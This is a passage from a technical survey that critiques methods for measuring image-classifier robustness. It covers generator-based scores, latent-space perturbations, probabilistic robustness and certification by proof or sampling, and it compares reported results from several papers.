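| The other nine | 71.4% | 83.3% | 34–47% |

The last column shows how much smaller each model's error rate under attack is on generated images. The three models with extra data have the three smallest gaps in percentage points. A plausible explanation is that StyleGAN2 was trained on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifiers. Networks are usually more robust on their training images than on new ones, and a generator's output may resemble the training images more than a new photograph does. Models also trained on other data would depend less on those photographs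 and so gain less. The generator may also leave out unusual cats and trucks that are hard to classify. Running AutoAttack on the training images, or on images from a generator trained on separate photographs, would help distinguish these explanations.

The five models in the second row take the top five places on generated images, but rank third, fourth, sixth, ninth and eleventh on real test images. They were trained on images from DDPM rather than StyleGAN2, so if the training data explains their lead, training on one generator's images helps with another's. The evidence isn't conclusive, because RobustBench also lists Rade's model as trained on synthetic images, and that model's error rate falls by only 44%. But many robust classifiers are now trained on synthetic images, and a benchmark of generated images may favour them. Someone choosing between models by their results on generated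 images would pick Rebuffi_70_ddpm, which is 3.4 points better than Rebuffi_extra on those images but 1.9 points worse on real photographs.

On ImageNet the difference mostly goes the other way. Four of the five models do worse on BigGAN images than on real ones, by 5.7 to 9.2 points, and the fifth does 1.4 points better, which is within sampling error. These results may not be comparable, because the leaderboard figures are for L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255, while Li and colleagues say they ran AutoAttack with L2 perturbations of size 0.5. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the L-infinity limit allows an L2 size of up to 6.1, so the L2 attack would be much weaker. If they did use it on ImageNet, the generated images must be considerably harder than the table suggests.

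An evaluator can't correct for the generator's error by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error seems to be positive on one dataset and negative on the other, and on CIFAR-10 it varies by nine points between models.

### Wrong labels

Label errors could explain part of the ImageNet result, because a classifier that correctly recognizes a mislabelled image is counted as wrong. The transfer bound also covers this case, since a dog among the generated cats has to be paired with a real cat, which increases W.

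On CIFAR-10, few of the generated images can have wrong labels. The best model classified 90.6% of the generated images correctly under attack, so at most 9.4% are mislabeled, unless the classifier makes the same mistakes as the generator. On ImageNet, where the generator has to keep 1,000 classes apart, no model classified more than 30.6% correctly, so the same argument can't rule out many wrong labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the generator producing valid images of the requested class, but treat ambiguous labels as beyond its scope.

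Sehwag and colleagues' comparison of generators suggests that labels matter. Three of the generators produce images without labels, so the researchers labelled those images with a classifier that is 99.0% accurate on real test images. Networks trained on them had clean accuracies of 92.3% to 94.8%, compared with 84.9% to 91.2% for the four generators that supply their own labels. WGAN-ALP and E2GAN have much worse FIDs than StyleGAN, yet networks trained on their images had higher clean accuracy. Better labels are a likely reason, though the images differ in other ways too. An evaluator could also relabel generated images with an accurate classifier, but would then be scoring models partly on how well they agree with that classifier.

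### What the usual quality scores leave out

Li and colleagues chose their generators by Inception Score. They computed the GREAT Score on CIFAR-10 with five GANs and one diffusion model, and found that generators with a higher Inception Score gave rankings closer to RobustBench's. They take this as evidence that a better generator gives a better measurement. However, six generators are few, and agreement with RobustBench is a weak test of the score. More importantly, the Inception Score measures only some of what makes a generator representative.

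To compute the Inception Score, one runs a network trained on ImageNet over the generated images. The score is high if the network is confident about each image and its answers vary from image to image. The calculation uses no real images. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) points out that a generator that memorizes one picture per ImageNet class gets a high Inception Score. If the GREAT Score were computed with such a generator, it would be an average over a thousand pictures instead of a distribution, and drawing more samples would only repeat them.

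FID does use real images. It fits one Gaussian distribution to the internal features a network computes for real images and another to those for generated images, then measures the distance between the two. It can therefore detect a class whose images are all alike. But it is biased for small samples, so it usually requires more than 50,000 images, and the features may not follow a Gaussian distribution. It also doesn't measure distance in pixels, so W can't be reliably inferred from a low FID. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) criticizes FID for merging fidelity (whether each image looks real) with diversity (whether the images cover the real variety), which means two generators with the same FID can fail in different ways.

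*Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (2019) found that both scores were much more sensitive to image quality than to coverage. GANs scored well despite leaving out parts of the data, while models with good coverage but blurrier images scored poorly. This is a problem for measuring robustness because the missing images may well be the unusual ones on which classifiers fail.

Later measures are meant to separate coverage from quality, usually by checking how many real images have a generated image nearby in some feature space. *CADMA* (2026) argues that most of these reduce coverage to geometry and proposes separate scores for mode dropping, where a generator leaves out a kind of image entirely, and mode collapse, where it produces too little variety. None of these scores bounds the error in a robustness measurement.

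### The case for a generator over a test set

An average over a distribution can be estimated from independent draws without knowing the distribution, and held-out test images are supposed to be such draws. This counts against Li and colleagues' argument that global robustness requires a generative model unless the true data distribution is known. The local score works on test images without any change, as Li and colleagues show by computing it for 500 images from the CIFAR-10 test set.

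The paper also cites proofs that certain families of GANs converge to the true distribution, but these hold only under particular conditions. The convergence happens as the amount of training data grows, and StyleGAN2 was trained on only 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

Sampling error on real images is much smaller than the error a generator can introduce. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality implies that measured robust accuracy under a given attack is within 1.4 points of its true value, with 95% confidence. The average gap between generated and real images on CIFAR-10 was 10.8 points, and about 160 labelled photographs are enough to keep sampling error within 10.8 points at the same confidence.

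Li and colleagues' numerical evidence against test sets is the unstable ImageNet ranking, which had a correlation of 0.907 ± 0.0256 over 100 trials. They describe this as a problem of undersampled or unrepresentative test data. The result can't show that the test set is unrepresentative, because both rankings draw on the same 50,000 photographs and a random subset of them has no bias relative to the whole.

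Ordinary sampling error may not explain the mean correlation of 0.907 either. Li and colleagues don't say how many models they ranked. If they ranked the five in their ImageNet comparison, each trial's correlation must be a multiple of 0.1, and the only way to get this mean and standard deviation is 93 trials at 0.9 and seven at 1. One pair of neighbours would then have changed places in 93 of the 100 trials. Random sampling can't explain that, because even two equally robust models would change places only about half the time. The closest two of the five are 0.92 points apart on the leaderboard, and samples of 10,000 should reverse a gap of that size in about one trial in twenty. A consistent difference between the two rankings, such as different attack settings, would explain the pattern better. If they ranked many more models, some of them nearly tied, 0.907 would be ordinary sampling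 noise. Such noise is about 4.5 times as large with the 500 images that the GREAT Score uses as with 10,000.

The case for generators is stronger where real images are scarce or sensitive. An auditor can test an online service with generated faces instead of uploading photographs of real people, provided the generator hasn't memorized its training images. A test set may contain only a few dozen examples of a rare group, while a generator with the right controls can produce thousands. It can also produce the same face with and without glasses, a pairing that photograph collections rarely include. Comparing such pairs removes much of the variation between people, although a control for glasses may also change apparent age or lighting.

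Even then, a small real sample is useful. If an auditor can get consent from 160 people in a group, accuracy under attack on their photographs has a 95% margin of about plus or minus 11 points. That is too wide to rank similar services, but narrow enough to reveal a generator that models the group badly. Sehwag and colleagues show that if a share p of the images is real and the rest are generated, the limit on the error falls from W to (1 − p) · W. If W is unknown, this gives a guarantee only when p = 1, meaning all the images are real, as in an ordinary test set.

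## Perturbations drawn from a learned model instead of a norm ball

In the measures described so far, a generator supplies the images and a norm ball limits how an attacker may change them. A generator can also supply the changes. Moving a latent code slightly and generating a new image from it produces a variation on the old image, perhaps the same face turned a little to the left or in softer light. An evaluator can then measure how far the code has to move before the classifier gets the image wrong.

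Researchers draw perturbations from a learned model because norm balls describe the natural variation of images badly. A change in the weather could brighten a 32 by 32 colour photograph by 20 levels out of 255, but the L2 size of that change is 4.35, nearly nine times the limit of 0.5 on RobustBench's L2 list. A slight turn of the camera also changes a large share of the pixels. Nearly every image inside the ball is the original photograph with faint static that no camera would produce. An attacker who can edit the image file can add that static, so norm balls still suit that threat. They suit a drone less well, because the drone will encounter many odd angles and shadows but few attackers who can edit individual pixels.

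### Distances between latent codes

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2021), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, adapted the usual performance measures to a generator's latent space. The simplest is latent generation accuracy, the share of generated images that the classifier labels correctly. Latent reconstruction accuracy starts from real photographs instead. An encoder turns each photograph into a latent code, the generator turns the code back into an image, and the classifier labels that image.

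The other measures perturb the code, either at random or in the most damaging way. Random noise causes a problem here that it doesn't cause in pixels. A generator learns from codes with a standard Gaussian distribution, and in 100 dimensions nearly all of these have a length close to 10. Adding standard Gaussian noise raises the typical length to about 14, where the generator has had almost no training and may produce nonsense. Buzhinsky and colleagues therefore use noise that preserves the distribution of the codes. For a standard Gaussian code z and independent standard Gaussian noise ν, the formula

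z′ = (z + s·ν) / √(1 + s²)

has this property, because z′ is again standard Gaussian whatever the noise level s. A small s gives a variation on the original image, and a very large one gives practically a fresh draw from the same class.

The worst case is the most damaging noise above a chosen likelihood. The likelihood of Gaussian noise depends only on its L2 length, so this limit is again a norm ball, but in the latent space. The share of images with no failing code within the limit corresponds to robust accuracy, and the mean distance to the nearest failing code corresponds to Ω(f).

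The search for a failing code uses projected gradient descent that also backpropagates through the generator. Each iteration generates an image from the current code, runs the classifier on it, and computes how the classifier's scores change with each pixel. The chain rule then converts this gradient into a direction in which to move the code. Repeating the search with different radii gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failing code, as with any attack.

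### Equal latent distances, unequal pixel changes

One unit of latent distance is one standard deviation of the latent code, which has no fixed size in pixels. Suppose a generator draws grey images of 32 by 32 pixels from a code of two numbers. The first number sets the brightness of a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, and the second sets the brightness of the other 1,008. In both cases one unit changes the brightness by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three classifiers get the original image right but fail under different conditions:

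| The classifier fails when | Distance to the nearest failing code | Minimal L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| the patch becomes at least 0.1 brighter on average | 1 | 0.40 |
| the rest of the image becomes at least 0.1 brighter on average | 1 | 3.17 |
| one particular patch pixel differs from the patch's average by at least 0.01 | no such code | 0.01 |

The first two classifiers tie in latent space, although fooling the second takes a pixel perturbation about eight times as large (0.1 · √1008 instead of 0.1 · √16). The third is by far the most fragile to pixel edits. It still gets a perfect latent score, because the score includes only failures that the generator can produce, and this generator always changes the 16 patch pixels together.

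Latent distances from different generators aren't comparable either, even if the generators produce the same images with the same probabilities. Suppose a second generator rotates the two-number code by half a turn per unit of the code's length, then applies the first generator. The rotation leaves the Gaussian distribution of codes unchanged, so the images are as likely as before. But the image that used to come from the code (1, 0) now comes from (−1, 0), while the image from (2, 0) still comes from (2, 0), because that code makes a full turn. If a classifier fails only on images almost identical to the one from (2, 0), the distance from the first image to a failure rises from 1 to about 3, even though the classifier and the distribution of images are unchanged. A GAN's training objective depends only on the images produced, so it doesn't favour either arrangement of the codes.

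### Classifiers trained to resist small perturbations

In a 2020 preprint of the same title, Buzhinsky and colleagues tested classifiers on three datasets. They used a GAN as the generator for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and PIONEER, which trains an encoder and a generator together, for CelebA faces and LSUN scenes. The published version has a fourth case study. In the preprint, they measured latent distance with a scaled L2 norm, but multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't make different generators comparable.

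The preprint's "robust" classifiers were trained on images with added Gaussian noise, not on attacks inside a norm ball. Noise training can also give some resistance to small pixel perturbations. In latent space, the nearest failing codes were no farther away than for ordinary networks, but the images at those codes differed more from the originals in their pixels.

Buzhinsky and colleagues report the same pattern in the published version. Latent robustness was associated with accuracy on clean images, but they found no similar association with conventional adversarial robustness. However, the images on which conventionally robust classifiers failed were farther from the originals in pixel distance and looked more different from them.

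The first two rows of the toy example suggest an explanation. Training with noise may remove failures along latent directions that barely change the pixels, but not along directions that change them a lot. The nearest failing code could then be about as far away as before but produce a more visibly different image. An evaluator who ranked the classifiers by latent distance alone would then conclude that the noise training had not helped.

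### On and off the manifold

The link with clean accuracy had already appeared in work by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They start from the common assumption that natural images lie on a manifold, a thin curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A perturbation can either move an image along this surface or push it off. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an image x̃ that the classifier gets wrong although the original class y is still the most likely one:

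f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′.

Here p is the true data distribution. The second condition matters because movement along the manifold can turn a real 5 into a real 6, and a classifier that then answers "6" is correct. Nobody can compute p, so Stutz and colleagues train a separate generator for each class and assume that everything the "5" generator produces is a 5. If a generator produces an image outside its class, the classifier's correct answer is counted as an error.

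They also built a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they know exactly. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by a known formula. Their other datasets were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CelebA faces. On each, they compared an ordinary attack, which could change every pixel by up to 0.3, with an on-manifold attack, which could change every number in the latent code by the same amount.

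Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. For each adversarial example on FONTS, they searched for the nearest image that the known formula could produce, and almost always got back the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about as large as the whole perturbation, so the attack had moved away from the manifold at nearly a right angle. They argue that this should be expected of a well-trained network, because its loss is low everywhere on the manifold near the image and so grows fastest in a direction pointing away from the manifold.

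The right angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any change to an image would be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. A FONTS image has 784 pixels, but with the font and letter fixed, the manifold has only six directions: two for shifting, two for shearing, one for scaling and one for rotation. Random noise typically has 99.6% of its length outside those six directions. For the handwritten digits, the researchers approximated the manifold near each image by a flat space through 50 neighbouring images, and noise would typically have about 97% of its length outside that space. The experiment does show that ordinary adversarial examples are unnatural images, but random noise of the same size would also have left the manifold, without fooling the network.

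To study generalization (accuracy on new images), Stutz and colleagues trained five networks at each of several training set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images. More training data lowered the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack. The ordinary attack's success rate hardly changed, except on networks trained against such attacks. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization, since an on-manifold adversarial example is a natural image that the classifier gets wrong. They attribute a weaker relationship on Fashion-MNIST to generated images that were not close enough to the network's real errors.

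That describes the individual failures correctly, but test error measures how common failures are, while the on-manifold attack measures how many images have a failure within reach. A network that is wrong on 1% of natural images might have all its failures in one remote part of the manifold, with few other images nearby, or have them scattered so widely that almost every image is near one. The networks in the experiment differed mainly in how much data they had trained on, and more data should improve both test error and on-manifold robustness. Comparing networks with the same test error would show whether the on-manifold attack reveals anything that clean accuracy doesn't.

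Both studies indicate that a classifier can become more robust in latent space without becoming harder to fool with pixel attacks. The valid guarantee in the GREAT Score's proof covers shifts of the latent code, so it doesn't ensure robustness to pixel attacks either.

On-manifold failures are more useful for training. When Stutz and colleagues trained networks on them, test error on FONTS fell considerably, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on the digits and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the learned generator approximated the data less well. Replacing the generator with worst-case shifts, shears, scalings and rotations restored the benefit on both datasets and worked better than random ones.

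In the same experiments, the effect of a given latent distance depended on the generator. With the exact FONTS formula, the limit of 0.3 allowed clear changes in a letter's position or slant. With a learned generator for the same letters, the same limit gave less pronounced changes, often only to a letter's boldness or details. On CelebA, most of the on-manifold adversarial examples were not very realistic, so a high success rate there may reflect flaws in the generator as well as the classifier.

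### The chance of failure under random perturbations

A worst-case search treats a failure that almost never happens the same as a common one. Probabilistic robustness, which Webb and colleagues formally defined in 2019, measures how often a classifier stays correct when the perturbations are random. For an image x with correct class y, a norm ball B and a distribution ω of perturbations within it, the two kinds of robustness are

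worst-case: R(x) = 1 if f(x + δ) = y for every δ in B, and 0 otherwise;

probabilistic: P(x, ω) = the probability that f(x + δ) = y when δ is drawn from ω.

If ω is uniform and one in a thousand perturbations in the ball fools the classifier, the probabilistic value is 99.9% and the worst-case value is zero. The probabilistic value is more relevant to sensor noise if ω describes the noise correctly. Researchers usually don't know the right distribution, so they use a uniform or Gaussian one for convenience.

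To avoid this choice, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, take the lowest probabilistic robustness over a whole set of admissible distributions:

N(x) = the infimum of P(x, ω) over all admissible ω.

The global version of each measure is its average over the data distribution, and for the same ball these averages satisfy

worst-case ≤ non-parametric ≤ probabilistic.

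To prove the first inequality, consider the worst-case value for an image. If it is 1, no perturbation in the ball makes the classifier fail, so every distribution gives 1. If it is 0, no probability can be lower. The second inequality holds because the lowest value over a set cannot exceed the value for any member. Averaging over images preserves both inequalities. The worst-case average is robust accuracy at the ball's radius.

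Wang and colleagues also prove that the first two measures are equal if the admissible set has no restrictions, because a distribution can then put all its probability on one adversarial perturbation. They show that a gap remains if every distribution is continuous and the failing perturbations have zero volume, but this rarely happens with neural networks because their scores vary continuously. If a wrong class scores strictly highest at one point, it also does so in a small region around that point, and every perturbation drawn from a sufficiently narrow continuous distribution inside that region causes an error. Unless the admissible distributions must have some minimum spread, the ideal measure is practically the same as robust accuracy, and any large gap in an experiment comes from the choice of distributions or from an imperfect search. Requiring a minimum spread would make the measure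 distinct, but someone would have to decide how much spread is realistic.

### How the perturbation distribution is learned

Despite the name, the practical method uses a parametric model, a mixture of 3, 7 or 12 Gaussian distributions. A small network sets the mixture's weights, means and covariances, and its training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images that the classifier gets right, and keep the classifier itself fixed.
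2. Compute features of each image and feed them to the small network, which outputs a mixture for that image. In some versions it also uses the correct label, or ignores the image.
3. Draw random vectors from the mixture and enlarge them to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which fills in pixels smoothly from their neighbours.
4. Squash the result so that no pixel changes by more than the chosen limit, and add it to the image.
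5. Adjust the small network to reduce the classifier's lead for the correct class.

Choosing one Gaussian from the mixture is a discrete step that blocks gradients, so the method trains with a weighted blend of all of them. To get the final score, it draws perturbations for each correctly classified test image and counts how often the classifier is still correct.

Unlike the latent-space methods, this one keeps the L-infinity norm ball and learns only how to distribute perturbations within it. It learns from the classifier's failures, without any examples of real sensor noise, fog or vibration, so nothing in the training makes the perturbations natural. Its score is a probability, so the only distance involved is the ball's radius, which has a clear meaning in brightness levels. The enlargement in step 3 favours smooth patterns, so failures that require fine-grained static may never affect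 the score.

### Experiments and the direction of the error

Wang and colleagues tested four network architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, mostly with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. Their percentages count only images that the network classifies correctly without a perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 stayed correct under 97.21% of uniform perturbations and 76.29% of those from the learned distribution, while AutoAttack fooled it on every image. Across all 12 combinations of network and dataset, the figures ranged from 83.48% to 97.21% for uniform perturbations and from 52.13% to 86.84% for learned ones, while AutoAttack left at most 0.02% of the images correctly classified.

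The averages are therefore in the order the theorem requires. But every network had almost no robustness at this perturbation size, so the comparison can't show whether the score would distinguish a hardened classifier from an undefended one.

Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative and intend it as a lower bound on the model's robustness. The learned distribution gives lower figures than uniform or Gaussian noise, but it is only one member of the admissible set, so its result can't be below the minimum over that set, apart from sampling error. They acknowledge in an appendix that their estimate is generally higher than the ideal value. It is thus an upper bound on that minimum, like the result of an attack, and some other admissible noise could make the classifier fail more often.

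Wang and colleagues' results show that their bound can be loose. They prove that the minimum score over distributions that may depend on the image can't be higher than the minimum over distributions that are the same for all images, because the first set includes the second. But their ResNet18 scored 84.17% with image-dependent perturbations and 73.25% with image-independent ones, so the image-dependent search missed the minimum by at least 10.92 points. Perturbations that depended only on the label gave 64.88%, and those that depended on both image and label gave 76.27%. The main comparison of networks uses this last version, even though the label-only version gave a much lower score for the same network.

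Longer training also lowered the score. On a small CIFAR-10 subset, the score fell from 50% after 100 epochs (passes over the training images) to 34% after 500 with a single Gaussian, and from 39% to 25% with a mixture of three. The search was therefore still finding worse perturbations after 100 epochs on the subset. The main experiments used 50 epochs, but an epoch on a small subset involves fewer updates, so how far the main results would fall with longer training can't be estimated from these figures.

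The score also changes with the network that supplies the image features in step 2. Each row below gives the scores of one CIFAR-10 classifier with features from three sources:

| Classifier under evaluation | Its own features | Features from ResNet18 | Features from ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 76.27% | 76.27% | 86.41% |
| ResNet50 | 86.81% | 80.12% | 86.81% |
| VGG16 | 74.47% | 74.99% | 86.03% |
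| WideResNet50 | 81.32% | 77.26% | 86.09% |

ResNet50 leads ResNet18 by 10.5 points when each classifier supplies its own features, by 3.9 points when ResNet18 supplies the features for both, and by 0.4 points when ResNet50 does. Much of ResNet50's apparent robustness seems to come from features that are less useful for finding damaging perturbations. Scores from different perturbation models therefore aren't comparable, even when the ball and the test images are the same. The standard deviations in the main comparison, all below 0.05 points for the learned distributions, don't include this source of error.

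An evaluator can reduce the problem by training several perturbation models for each classifier and keeping the lowest score, much as RobustBench keeps the most successful attack. For ResNet18, this would lower the score in the main comparison from 76.29% to 64.88%.

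## Guarantees over a generator's outputs, by proof and by sampling

A guarantee, unlike a search for damaging perturbations, has to account for failures that nobody found. One way is to prove that a property holds for every image in some set that a generator can produce. Another is to test a random sample of the generator's images and work out how many failures the sample could have missed.

### Every image on a latent segment

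If we encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image, decoding points along the line segment between the two latent codes gives pictures of a head turning from one side to the other. There are infinitely many of these pictures, so testing them one at a time can't prove anything about all of them.

Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*, presented GenProve, a tool that handles the whole segment at once. An earlier preprint, *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020), describes the method under the name ApproxLine. Most verifiers enclose the images in a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the set contains both head positions, it also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a blurred double exposure that the generator would never produce. The classifier may well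 misclassify that image, and then the proof fails.

ApproxLine instead follows the path itself through the generator and then the classifier. Both networks alternate linear layers with ReLU steps, which replace negative values with zero.

1. A linear layer turns a segment into another segment, so computing the two endpoints is enough.
2. A ReLU step bends a segment wherever one of its coordinates crosses zero. The tool cuts the segment at those points, and each piece stays straight.
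3. The number of pieces can grow very quickly. When there are too many, the tool replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with a box, which records only the smallest and largest value of each coordinate.
4. Interval arithmetic carries the boxes through the remaining layers. It may make a box larger than necessary, but never too small.

Each piece or box has a weight, the share of the original segment that it covers. In the preprint's example with two coordinates, the path runs through (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2), and its four segments have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The ReLU step cuts the first and third segments in half, which makes six pieces. A box from (0, 2) to (1, 4.5) encloses five of them and has a weight of 0.6, and the last segment has the remaining 0.4. After the final layer, the whole box is on the correct side of the decision boundary, but the segment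 crosses it, so at least 60% of the path is classified correctly. Cutting the segment at the boundary gives the exact share. If three quarters of the segment were on the correct side, the share would be 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

A box that straddles the boundary adds nothing to the lower bound and its full weight to the upper bound, so the gap between the bounds is the total weight of such boxes. If every piece and box is on the correct side, the property holds for every image on the segment, which is the deterministic guarantee. Otherwise, the tool gives proven bounds on the probability that the property holds at a uniformly random point on the segment.

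Mirman and colleagues tested this on 64-by-64-pixel CelebA faces. The generator had 74,128 neurons, and the classifier, which detects 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young", had 24,676. For each attribute, they bounded the share of the segment on which the classifier gives the same answer as at the first endpoint. This measures consistency, not correctness, since a classifier that wrongly reports a hat at every point on the segment would score 100%.

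On 100 random pairs of photographs with matching attributes, the bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and the computation took under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Exact propagation without boxes often ran out of memory. A method based on convex sets was faster but proved nothing. Testing random points on the segment often hit the 60-second limit before reaching the same precision at 99.99% confidence. Reaching it can take about 3.8 million images when the true share is near one half.

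For one face and its mirror image, the tool proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stay the same throughout the turn. The other eight changed during it. When the researchers moved another face's code in a direction that adds a moustache, 30 attributes provably stayed the same, including "bald" and "young". For "no beard", the proven share was between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

These bounds are very tight, but they cover only the segments tested. Estimating average consistency over all such pairs of photographs from 100 random pairs leaves a sampling error of up to 0.136 with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. That is about 70 times the gap between the proven bounds. The segments also include only changes that the generator makes between two codes, so the bounds don't apply to pixel perturbations.

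Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, extended the approach to many kinds of image change, each represented by a direction in latent space. They require these directions to be independent, so that changing the hair doesn't also change the age, and continuous, so that the segment includes all the intermediate images.

### What a run without failures proves

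Sampling can extend a local guarantee to a whole distribution. Suppose a local check passes an image only if no perturbation within a fixed radius changes the classifier's correct answer. Such a check is called sound. If a share ε or more of the generator's images fail it, a random image passes with probability at most 1 − ε, and n independent images all pass with probability at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

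This is no more than δ once

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ)/ε is about 300, so 300 images are enough. If all 300 pass, the share of the generator's images that fail is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the share is below 0.1% takes 3,000 images, all of which must pass. These numbers don't depend on the size of the images or the network, although those sizes affect how much computation each check takes. The number of images needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, rather than 1/ε² as in the GREAT Score's sample-size theorem.

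The images must be independent draws, and the evaluator must choose the radius before seeing the results. Trying smaller and smaller radii until all 300 images pass would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

A perfect run is also unrealistic for most image classifiers. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench fails on about 26% of test images at the leaderboard's perturbation size, so it would practically never classify 300 images in a row without a failure. When a run includes failures, an exact binomial bound can still limit the failure rate. With three failures in 500 images, the rate is at most about 1.5% with 95% confidence, and with 130 failures it is at most about 29%.

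A sound check may also reject some robust images, which makes the classifier look worse than it is but leaves the guarantee true.

### Why an attack can't replace the check

Now suppose the evaluator runs an attack on each image and counts the image as passing if the attack finds nothing. Let φ be the share of images that have an adversarial perturbation, and let c be the share of those on which the attack succeeds. A random image then passes with probability 1 − cφ, so 300 passes show only that cφ is below 1%, which means

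φ < 1% / c.

An attack that succeeds on half the vulnerable images gives a limit of 2%, and one that succeeds on one in a hundred gives no limit. The evaluator doesn't know this success rate, c, and measuring it would require the sound check that the attack was supposed to replace. Testing more images doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of cφ more precise.

Even a strong attack can have a c below 1. An adaptive attack lowered the measured robust accuracy of one RobustBench model from 71.28% to 64.20%, so at least 35.80% of the images were vulnerable. AutoAttack had succeeded on 28.72%, so its c was at most 0.80. A gradient-based attack can have a c close to zero against a defence that masks gradients.

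Certifiers can also fail if their code doesn't do what the proof assumes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier certifiers for networks of the kind Leino and colleagues proposed were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. One cause is power iteration, a common method for finding how much a layer can stretch its input. It approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives too small a Lipschitz constant and too large a certified radius. Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier and proved its code correct with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

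### Guarantees that depend on the classifier's confidence

One way to make failures rarer is to consider only images on which the classifier is confident. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, prove a guarantee of this kind for every confidence threshold and every radius at once. Write conf(x) for the classifier's softmax confidence in its answer on x, and r(x) for the distance that the local check returns. If no sampled image has both conf(x) ≥ κ and r(x) < ρ, then

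Pr( r(X) < ρ, given that conf(X) ≥ κ ) < ε / p_min.

This holds for all such pairs of ρ and κ simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample. Confident images must make up at least a share p_min of all images, so κ can be no higher than the level that, based on the sample, at least that share reaches.

The proof places each image on a plane according to its confidence and its distance. The counterexamples to a given pair (ρ, κ) are the images with confidence of at least κ and distance below ρ, which fill one corner of the plane. With high probability, a large enough sample contains a point in every such corner that has probability ε or more. Such a sample is called an ε-net. Because corners are such simple shapes, the required sample size depends only on ε and δ, not on the classifier or the number of pixels.

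With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires 989,534 images to cover all pairs at once. Ruling out a single corner chosen in advance would take about 53,000, with the same half of δ that the proof uses for this step.

The result is a curve that gives a radius for each confidence level. Suppose four sampled images have confidences of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99 and distances of 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05. At a confidence of 0.80, the curve gives 0.02, the smallest distance among the three images with at least that confidence. A fragile image with high confidence therefore limits the radius at every confidence level up to its own.

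Blohm and colleagues measured L-infinity distances with two kinds of local check. One ran PGD in many tiny steps and recorded the distance to the first adversarial example. The other, the only sound check of the two, used auto_LiRPA, a tool that bounds how far a network's outputs can move within a norm ball. The table shows results for networks trained against attacks.

| Network and data | Parameters | Local check | Images per run | Limit on the share (ε / p_min) | Minutes per run | Runs consistent with the guarantee |
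|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, MNIST | 39,000 | auto_LiRPA | 31,635 | 5% | 8.3 | 25 of 25 |
| ConvBig, MNIST | 1.7 million | auto_LiRPA | 31,635 | 5% | 246 | 13 of 15 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 272,000 | PGD | 989,534 | 1% | 133 | 25 of 25 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 9.5 million | PGD | 989,534 | 1% | 308 | 22 of 25 |

The CIFAR-10 rows therefore bound how often this version of PGD would find an adversarial example closer than the curve allows, but they don't guarantee robustness. The last column doesn't test whether PGD missed any adversarial examples, because the researchers used the same check on the test images. Both checks also test only whether the classifier's answer changes, not whether it was right, so a confident and stable mistake counts as robust.

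The images were also not independent draws from the data distribution. For each network, the researchers took the fifth of the training set it had not seen, about 10,000 images for CIFAR-10, and added Gaussian noise to make roughly 99 variants of each image. The theorem therefore applies to noisy copies of those photographs. Using each photograph once, without noise, would give a weaker guarantee about a more relevant distribution. The same formula gives ε = 0.72% for 10,000 images, so the share below the curve would be under 2.9% at confidence levels that at least a quarter of all images reach.

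They also prove what happens if the sampled distribution differs from the real one. Let Λ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The limit then rises from ε / p_min to

(ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ).

With the PGD settings, this exceeds 100% once Λ reaches about 0.5%. Image generators have a far larger Λ. If a network can tell real images from generated ones with accuracy A, when half are real, then Λ is at least 2A − 1. Sehwag and colleagues' discriminator was right 98.3% of the time even for the best of their seven CIFAR-10 generators, so Λ was at least 96.6%. Like the Wasserstein bound, this theorem therefore can't transfer a guarantee from those generators to real photographs.

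The curves held up fairly well on real test images, with 211 of 230 runs on 40 networks consistent with the guarantee. The other 19 were not, although one would expect only two or three exceptions at δ = 0.01. Blohm and colleagues trace many of the exceptions to particular validation splits, which suggests that the noisy copies sometimes represented the real distribution badly.

### The cumulative robustness curve

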